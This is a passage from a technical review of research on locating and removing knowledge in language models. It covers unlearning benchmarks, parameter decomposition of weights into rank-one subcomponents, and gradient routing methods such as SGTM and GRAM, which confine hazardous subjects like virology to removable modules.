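| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Whole network | 0% | 20% |

An edit guided by attribution patching, a gradient-based method like EAP, hid the facts perfectly in one format but left most of them available in another. Similarly, after the edits to individual athletes, probes in the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly if the edits were guided by effects on the output, but much less well if they were guided by fact lookup. This difference was not consistent across models. In Gemma-2-9B, edits to the whole network, to all MLPs or to random MLPs did about as well as fact-lookup edits on the probe test.

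### Concept vectors

In 2025, Yihuai Hong and co-authors published ConceptVectors, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning changes particular value vectors. They looked for value vectors that raise the probability of many words related to one concept, such as Harry Potter, and kept those whose disruption made a model worse at answering questions about that concept but not about others. Existing unlearning methods made the model worse at answering but hardly changed these vectors. Directly disrupting the vectors removed more of the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

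This is evidence that common methods can hide knowledge while leaving a usable source of it in place. It doesn't show that a concept usually has a single source, because the benchmark includes only concepts for which the search found a suitable vector. The vectors also may not be the storage site, since pretraining could have changed many other weights while learning the same concept. Boglioni and colleagues raise a related problem. If researchers use a site found by a localization method to judge other methods, they measure only whether the methods agree. Planted sites avoid this problem, but the model learned the planted knowledge in an unusual way.

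### Relearning as evidence about location

A relearning test can show that some knowledge survived unlearning, but not which weights still hold it. If B returns after an edit to g in the three-weight network, we learn that some knowledge remained, but not that it is in s_B, because a copy elsewhere in a larger network could have the same effect. To learn about its location, researchers have to vary where they edit, hold everything else fixed, and compare how much returns.

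In the two planted-site experiments, Lee and colleagues compare equal regions and Boglioni and colleagues retrain the models after unlearning, but neither group does both. Adding a relearning test to the TOFU experiment would be straightforward, because its first step already produces the model that was never trained on the forget set. After unlearning in each region, researchers could retrain all three models on half of the forget set and test them on the rest. They would have to split the questions by author, since some facts about an author may help a model guess other facts about the same author.

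If the same amount of knowledge returned after unlearning at the storage site as after unlearning at the other region, the site would have no special role in removal under that objective. If less returned after unlearning at the site, the site would be a better place for removal, even though it is no better for suppressing the answers. The comparison should also include the exact reset, which restores the storage site's value vectors to their values before training on the forget set. This recreates the model that never saw the forget set, so it removes the knowledge under any relearning test. Editing another region doesn't guarantee this, and neither does applying an unlearning objective to the storage site, which may produce weights far from the original ones.

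## Splitting the weights into components

Researchers trying to locate knowledge they did not plant mostly search the activations or the parts built into the network's design, such as heads and layers. Parameter decomposition instead searches the weights. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. The network should need only a few of the components on any one input.

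Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single component could hold all of it. Removing that component should change the output when, and only when, the network uses the fact.

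Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the requirements in their current form:

- the components sum to the network's weights;
- as few components as possible matter on any one input;
- the components that don't matter on an input can be ablated there, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output;
- each component is as simple as possible.

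Without the first requirement, the components could describe a different network that behaves the same way, and without the last, the whole network would count as a single component.

### Description length

Infinitely many sums satisfy the first requirement, so we need the other requirements to select one. Braun and colleagues justify their choice by the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. To describe what a network did on one input, we could list the components it used and write out each one. This description is shorter when the network uses fewer components and when those components are simpler. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity mainly by rank. Writing out a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally takes a million numbers, but it takes only 2,000 if the matrix has rank one.

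Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps the k components with the largest effects and trains their sum to reproduce the original network's output. One further loss penalises high-rank components, and another penalises any difference between the sum of all the components and the network's weights. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, including one that spreads each function over several layers. It recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

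The method was impractical for larger networks, because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only for a narrow range of k, and nobody knows the right k for a real network in advance.

### Rank-one subcomponents

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. They write each weight matrix as

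W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Here v_c is the subcomponent's read direction and u_c is its write direction, as in the rank-one parts of a LoRA update. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network, trained at the same time, assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each input. The researchers then replace W with

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

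and r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full.

Training minimises three terms: the difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks, a penalty Σ|g_c|ᵖ on the importances, and the squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents. Because of the penalty, a subcomponent can keep a high importance only if weakening it would damage the output.

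This method recovered the known mechanisms in all three of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. One of the earlier networks compresses five inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them, and usually only one input is active at a time. Its first weight matrix has rank two, so two subcomponents are enough to represent it, but most inputs would then need both. With five subcomponents, one per input, each input needs only its own. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) explains that the method selects the five because it favors having few subcomponents active at once.

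### The identity matrix

The smallest case in which the choice of parts is ambiguous is a network that returns its two-dimensional input unchanged. Its weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, which for any angle θ equals

r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ, where r₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and r₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ).

At θ = 0, one part passes on the first coordinate and the other passes on the second. At 45 degrees, one part passes on whatever lies along the diagonal (1, 1) and the other whatever lies along (1, −1). The number of parts that an input needs depends on the inputs:

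| Inputs | Parts needed at θ = 0 | Parts needed at θ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Always (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread evenly in all directions | 2, almost always | 2, almost always |

In the first row, the split along the axes is the only one that needs just one part per input, even if we allow non-perpendicular parts and any number of spares. The part that handles (1, 0) must output (1, 0), so it can write only in that direction. It therefore can't handle (0, 1), and since it must be possible to ablate it on that input, it must output zero there. These two outputs determine the whole part, which keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second. The same reasoning determines the other part, and any further part would have to output zero on both inputs.

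In the third row, the angle cannot be identified. Rotating both parts has the same effect on their scores as rotating all the inputs in the opposite direction, and evenly spread inputs have the same distribution after any rotation. A criterion that treats all directions alike therefore gives every angle the same score, as happened with Gaussian factors.

Whether to split the identity also depends on how simplicity is measured. In the first row, the undivided identity also uses one component per input, so the only reason to split it is a preference for low rank. In the third row, splitting it doubles the number of components in use without reducing their total rank, so it is better left whole.

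Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey encountered this when they inserted a 2×2 identity matrix between the layers of the five-input network. Their method returned two subcomponents that were both active on every input. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* notes that this particular pair has no special meaning, but grouping the two because they are always active together recovers the identity.

The weights are the same in all three rows of the table, so they can't determine the components by themselves. The components also depend on the distribution of inputs and the measure of simplicity. A claim that one component of a language model holds a certain fact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text and losses used for the decomposition.

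### Ablations chosen to do damage

The argument for the first row relies on being able to ablate each unneeded part by itself. Suppose instead that we test only what happens when all the unneeded parts are removed together. The identity can also be split into four rank-one parts, which turn an input (x, y) into

- (x + y, 0),
- (0, x + y),
- (−y, 0),
- (0, −x).

These parts add up to (x, y). The first part alone gives the right answer on the input (1, 0), and the second does on (0, 1). This split would therefore pass the weaker test with one part per input, even though it differs from the split along the axes. But removing only the fourth part on the input (1, 0) changes the output to (1, 1) instead of leaving it at (1, 0).

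Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of this failure. We could invent one component for each text in the training data, built to reproduce the network's output on that text, and one more to make the components sum to the weights. Each text would need only its own component if all the others were ablated together. The result would be a lookup table with no information about how the network works. Requiring that the other components can be ablated in any combination rules this out, because leaving some of them in would ruin the output.

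Nobody can test every combination, and random masks mostly produce typical ones. Suppose the output fails only when 20 particular subcomponents are below half strength and 20 others are above it. If all 40 have importance 0, a random mask meets this condition with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 version of the method, also uses gradients to search for the masks that change the output most, and trains the subcomponents to preserve the output under those masks. Each mask that damages the output rules out a decomposition that might have passed with random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without this step, an adversarial search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

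Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each move one logit by 0.1, half up and half down. A random mask typically changes the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower the logit would raise it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want such noise to make all 100 count as important. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore use one set of damaging masks for a whole batch of texts, so that the masks can't be fitted to the noise in each text separately. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

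### Penalties and clusters

Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity, because a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely active together. The importance penalty gives no reason to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, proportional to

Σ F_c log₂(1 + F_c),

where F_c is the sum of |g_c|ᵖ over all the tokens in a batch. If a subcomponent is fully important on 512 tokens, its term in the sum is about 4,609. Two subcomponents that are each important on 256 of them contribute about 4,099 together, so splitting lowers the penalty. The justification again comes from description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more outputs, so its numbers have to be written more precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and say that a principled measure of simplicity is still missing.

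They also made the sum exact by treating any difference between W and its subcomponents as an extra component, which is penalised for its size and must always be removable. The three methods differ as follows:

| Requirement | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to the weights | Approximate | Approximate | Exact, with a small remainder |
| Few needed per input | Keep the top k by gradient | Penalise importance | Penalise importance |
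| Test of the unneeded parts | Remove them all at once | Random masks | Random and damaging masks |
| Simplicity | Penalise rank | Rank one | Rank one, with a frequency penalty |

A mechanism may need more than one rank or more than one weight matrix, so the subcomponents still have to be grouped. For the toy networks this was easy, because the mechanisms were known. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups that minimise

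Σ sᵢ(log₂ K + α·rᵢ).

Here K is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is active, and rᵢ is its rank. The first term is the description length needed to specify which group is active, and the second is the length needed to write that group out.

The researcher chooses α, and the groups can depend heavily on it. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, two of which contain a single subcomponent each. If each of these subcomponents is active in half the cases where the other is, merging them lowers the cost only if α is below about 6.6. If the overlap is 90% instead of half, the limit is about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they mostly interpreted individual subcomponents instead of groups. Their clustering also does not account for mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, as the query and key parts of an attention mechanism often do.

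### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average of 205 were active at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

The original model has an average prediction error of 2.71. With all the subcomponents switched on, the error is 2.72. It rises to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the active subcomponents. An error of 2.94 is worse than it appears, because the original model had reached that level after about 12% of its training.

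The third requirement holds only roughly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.3. Masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore destroy the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the decomposition with transcoders, which are sparse codes trained to imitate MLPs. For a given number of active parts, the decomposition increased the prediction error less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output instead, and the best of these increased the error by 0.18, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition. But when errors could pass from one layer to the next, transcoders trained on clean inputs increased the prediction error by 2.9 to 3.5. The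 decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. This suggests that the subcomponents reproduce more of the network's own computation, while the transcoders had partly adapted to the conditions of their training.

The results on feature splitting, a known problem with sparse autoencoders, are also encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the transcoder's size.

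In a second comparison, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, whereas 57% of the features in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one. This result is harder to interpret because a low percentage could mean either that subcomponents don't split or that many have no match at all. Agreement between seeds suggests that missing matches may partly explain the low percentage.

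### Agreement between decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with five random seeds. For each part in one run they found the most similar part in another, then averaged the cosine similarities:

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Write directions u | 0.48 |
| Read directions v | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents uvᵀ | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
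| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 to 0.81 |

The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. This score is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but it is low for a method meant to find a network's mechanisms, especially since several subcomponents in one run may be matched to the same subcomponent in the other.

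Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and think there may be a space of equally good ones. None of the papers on the three methods proves a general theorem, comparable to the one for sparse codes, about when the four requirements have only one solution. Without such a theorem, the disagreement could come from a real ambiguity or from incomplete training. The method's weak resistance to damaging masks makes incomplete training a plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out a real ambiguity.

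### A hand edit

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to change the model by hand. They took a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA updates trained to do the same thing. An update trained on ten examples changed the model's behaviour less than the hand edit did on nearby text, but more on other text. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects on both kinds of text. They acknowledge that they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

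The experiment shows that a subcomponent can be a convenient place to intervene. It is weaker evidence of where the emoticon capability is located, because the researchers found at least six subcomponents in the same matrix that respond to emoticons and edited only one. The edit also gave that subcomponent a new function, so its success is little evidence of how the others contribute to the model's usual emoticons.

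### Tests by other researchers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to a small transformer that had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat the token that followed it. The method recovered the expected two attention steps. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed one subcomponent each, while the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be repeated, needed 11.

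Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Three subcomponents in the first MLP were active only on parts of the athletes' names. Removing the directions tied to one athlete from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on its answer for the other athlete. They suggest that they may have found where the network "stored" these facts, which would be much earlier than the middle layers that causal tracing had pointed to.

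Two sentences can't support such a precise claim, because they don't distinguish a subcomponent that links Woods to golf from one that recognises the name and supplies everything the model knows about him. Asking the edited model for other facts about Woods would help to separate these possibilities. Even then, the result would describe what the finished weights do, not where training stored the facts. Christensen and Smith warn that, with so few examples, unused subcomponents can take on computations that the original model never performed. They added further losses to discourage this.

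*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports a less favourable test of the adversarial method, applied to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Cao and colleagues also removed the components with the largest effect on a chosen feature and measured how selectively this changed the feature, as a ratio to the result of removing random components. A ratio of 1 means no improvement over random choice.

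| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text identified, adversarial method | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd text identified, their own method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Selectivity ratio, adversarial method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Selectivity ratio, their own method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, the adversarial method's components were no easier to interpret than chance. Poor tuning may partly explain this, since Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate and loss weights for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning both for each new model. However, a version that adjusted its sparsity automatically did little better.

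The rival method ties each component to a sparse feature of the activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output on real text. It drops the requirements that the components sum to the weights and that unneeded ones can be ablated in any combination. Its components may be more useful for editing, but any ambiguity in the sparse features carries over to them.

These results don't establish whether large networks have separable mechanisms. Better training might still find them where these attempts failed, and the successes were in toy networks, where the researchers knew in advance what the networks should contain. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network uses different parts of its weights on different inputs, and note that without this modularity there would be no separate parts to find.

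## Training a capability into a chosen place

Developers who control a network's training can choose in advance where a capability will go, as Boglioni and colleagues did with the personal data in LACUNA. Parameter decomposition instead looks for separate parts in a network that wasn't trained to have them. Developers usually choose the location so that they can remove the capability later. They train dangerous knowledge into one region, then delete that region before releasing the model.

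A simpler approach is to leave the dangerous data out of training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which cut a model's performance above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. But the model still learns from any dangerous text that the filter misses.

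Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the dangerous data and controlling which weights it can change. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Reserve a region of the network for the capability, and label the training examples that teach it.
2. Run the whole network on each example and calculate the gradient as usual.
3. Multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the label. For a labelled example, the mask is 0 outside the reserved region, so only the reserved weights change.
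4. After training, ablate the reserved region.

The update for an example z is

w ← w − η·m(z)·∇L(z),

where w is the list of weights, η is the learning rate, L(z) is the error and m(z) is the mask, which has one entry for each weight. Ordinary training is the case where every entry is 1.

### One routed update

Suppose a layer has two blocks with one weight each. The developer will keep the block with weight r and ablate the one with weight q. When the network is asked about a dangerous fact, both blocks receive an input of 1, so the output is r + q. The correct answer is 1, and the error is ½(1 − r − q)². Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

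In ordinary training, the first update raises both weights by 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. They keep rising until r = q = 0.5, and ablating q then leaves an output of 0.5. With routing, the mask blocks the change to r, so the first update gives r = 0 and q = 0.1. Training ends at r = 0 and q = 1, and ablating q then leaves an output of 0.

### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the gradients of activations in a few layers. This also changes the updates to earlier layers, and it doesn't stop the matrix that reads the masked activations from learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead masked the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. They call this selective gradient masking (SGTM). It treats three kinds of training data differently:

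| Training data | Forward pass | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Reserved region only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | Reserved region set to zero | All except the reserved region |

The last row teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved region, so that ablation does less damage.

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish afterwards. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer for Spanish. To imitate a classifier's mistakes, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Whenever any labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the model learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish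 unlabelled, the SGTM model's final performance on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

The second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, and articles on other subjects probably also contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each model's error as a compute penalty, where a penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same error with 95% less computation.

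| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related sciences | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related sciences. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they trained on extra general text in place of the missing articles.

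Shilov and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its error on biology matched the ordinary model's. This took 50 steps for a model to which RMU, an unlearning method, had been applied after training, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both the strict filter and SGTM.

SGTM had left the model slightly worse at everything, so its slow relearning might have reflected general damage. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was no better than that of the SGTM model. This time the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its error on biology fell faster at first, so ablation had probably hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it. Overall, the ablated network behaved much like one that had never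 seen the biology articles but had picked up some biology from the rest of Wikipedia.

### Absorption

SGTM has an advantage over filtering when labels are missing, even though unlabelled examples can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues explain this by a process they call absorption, in which labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved region. These features then help the network predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

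The two-block layer shows the effect when only half of the examples are labelled. Every example changes q, but only the unlabelled half changes r, so r grows about half as fast. Training ends at r = ⅓ and q = ⅔, and ablating q leaves an output of ⅓. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled half, the network would have learned the full answer from the other half. In general, if a share p of the examples is labelled, the output after ablation is (1 − p)/(2 − p).

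Larger networks may show stronger absorption. If a block's output is the product of two weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the block that has already learned more learns faster.

The explanation requires the reserved region to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design in which only one of two MLPs in each layer processes a given text. In DEMix, unlabelled text about the target subject goes through the MLP that the developer will keep. The target MLP can't reduce the error on text it doesn't process, so nothing stops the kept MLP from learning the subject. As the explanation predicts, ablating DEMix's target MLP removed the capability only when every target example was labelled.

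The effect can also extend to related subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that the word "California" could update only the weights that write to one chosen coordinate of the activations in 13 layers. The words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted updates from those words.

To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues ran unlabelled English and Spanish text through a trained SGTM model without masks and measured the size of each gradient relative to the weights it would change. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved region, and English text mainly changed the rest. But the weights outside the region received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone doesn't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. The model had also already specialised by training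 with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't show how it would have specialised with labels missing.

### Separate modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to several capabilities at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives every layer a small MLP for each subject, alongside a large core MLP that is always active. A developer can then turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In the main experiment, models with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

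Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the share of the ordinary model's training that would give the same error as the model being tested. In a test where half the training data had no labels, they turned off all four modules. The compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed more of the capability. This fits the absorption account, but it doesn't show that the model used the virology module in particular for unlabelled virology text, because unlabelled text could update all four modules and the test turned them all off. Roland and colleagues say the account still needs direct investigation.

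When all the data had labels, a simpler method worked about as well as GRAM. It trains a core model on filtered data, freezes it and adds a LoRA update for each subject. This also fixes the location in advance, since the labelled data can change only the update. When half the labels were missing, however, the core model learned from the unlabelled text, so LoRA had the same compute ratio as filtering, 0.85. Combining several LoRA updates also made the model worse, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

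Another design uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into certain experts and then fine-tunes the whole model in the ordinary way. The router continues to send hazardous text to those experts, so most of what the model learns from that text goes into them. The developer deletes these experts from the public version and keeps them for authorised users. No mask protects the other weights during fine-tuning, so the separation depends on the router sending hazardous text to the right experts.

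### What the design identifies

Strict masking guarantees one claim about localization, that the labelled examples changed only the reserved weights. Researchers therefore know where the network stored what it learned from those examples, which they usually can't know for an ordinary network. The guarantee requires no assumption about sparsity or independence, because the developer controlled the updates.

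The design doesn't guarantee the stronger claim that the capability is located in the reserved region. In the half-labelled example, the labelled data changed only q, but a third of the answer was in r. The other weights can also learn the capability from related subjects or build it from general skills.

Labelled data can also affect the other weights indirectly. In the same example, r stopped at ⅓ because the labelled data had already raised q. Ablation therefore doesn't recreate the network that training without the labelled data would have produced, even if no labelled example changed r directly.

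Some designs relax the masks. In GRAM's main experiment, half of the batches of labelled text also updated the core. Roland and colleagues varied this share in a smaller model trained on children's stories, where the capabilities were topics. As the share rose from 0 to 1, the average compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics whose modules were on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics whose modules were off. More sharing made the model better at the topics it was meant to keep but made removal of the others less effective.

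### Measuring leakage

Leakage is knowledge of the target subject that ends up outside the reserved region. Ablating the region and measuring the rise in error is not a sufficient test for it, because ablation can damage everything the network does. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Ablating those units raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate effect was not specific to virology. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology documents. The error on virology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. This is better evidence of selective removal, though comparison with a model of the same size trained on data with virology filtered out would help show how much virology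 knowledge the difference represents.

Shilov and colleagues defined leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to do as well as the ablated model, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the ablated model had seen. In one run, the SGTM model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. By the same definition, filtering has a leakage of 100%. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

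These leakage figures may be too low, because ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it retains some capability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues adjusted the outputs for this elsewhere in the paper, but not when measuring leakage.

Several tests together would give stronger evidence:

- Compare the ablated network with one trained without the labelled data, and match the two for general ability.
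- Leave different shares of the target data unlabelled, including kinds of text that a classifier would be likely to miss, not just a random sample.
- Retrain both networks on part of the target subject and test them on another part.
- Ask for the knowledge in several formats, as Guo and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.
- Train the same network without masks and ablate the same region, to check that the routing caused the effect.

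### Narrow facts and broad capabilities

Leakage is easiest to define for a fact that appears in only one source. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, each of which they could remove separately. Every MLP layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determined a random set of 100 units from the pool, and a unit in the pool was active only for articles whose sets included it.

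Unlike strict gradient routing, this design lets every article change the shared units. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts found in only one article still collect in that article's own units, because updates from other articles interfere less there. They tested removal by switching from the article's units to those of the most similar article, and compared the result with a model retrained without the article. Facts that the retrained model didn't know largely disappeared. Facts that appeared in several articles survived, as did those the retrained model could infer from other knowledge. A model can therefore still know some of an article's facts after the article has been correctly removed.

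This design locates each article's knowledge in a combination of 100 units, each shared by about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's units would remove only 1.25% of another article's units on average, but deleting the units of 100 articles would remove about 72%. Switching to other units instead of deleting them avoids this damage but leaves the knowledge in the weights, where anyone with the model and its method of choosing units could turn it back on.

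Much of a broad capability may come from data outside the target subject. In the experiment on children's stories, filtered models that had never seen a topic still had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on it, because most of what they needed was ordinary English and common story patterns. GRAM's ratio with the topic's module off was 0.77. Even with perfect isolation, the module would contain only what the labelled stories add to the rest of the training data.

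The remaining ability is a greater concern for dangerous skills. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons, so a model might work out some of the missing steps after ablation. Removing specialised subjects may work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both filtering and GRAM as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models learn more from specialised text that they couldn't learn from general text. But they measured prediction error, which may not show whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

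### Costs

The developer has to choose the capabilities and label the data before training. Ghosal and colleagues can remove a whole article, but they have no general way to remove, say, one person's data from many articles unless they defined that data as a source in advance. Labels must also be consistent. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the design that Ghosal and colleagues built on, found that isolation worked less well when repeated copies of a text often had different labels.

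Routing can also weaken the full model that authorised users would receive. Before ablation, the SGTM model trained on Wikipedia had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because the small reserved region had to learn the subject almost alone. A larger region and looser masks reduced this penalty to 30%, and the penalty after ablation was still 88%. However, routing can require less compute than filtering when a developer needs several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues produced five combinations of capabilities with the compute needed to train one model, while filtering required five training runs.

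Routing can control where an existing model stores what it learns next, but it doesn't move knowledge already spread through the model's weights, so it can't locate or remove that knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing when further training pretrained models. Ablation then reduced the unwanted behaviour, including forms their detector had missed.
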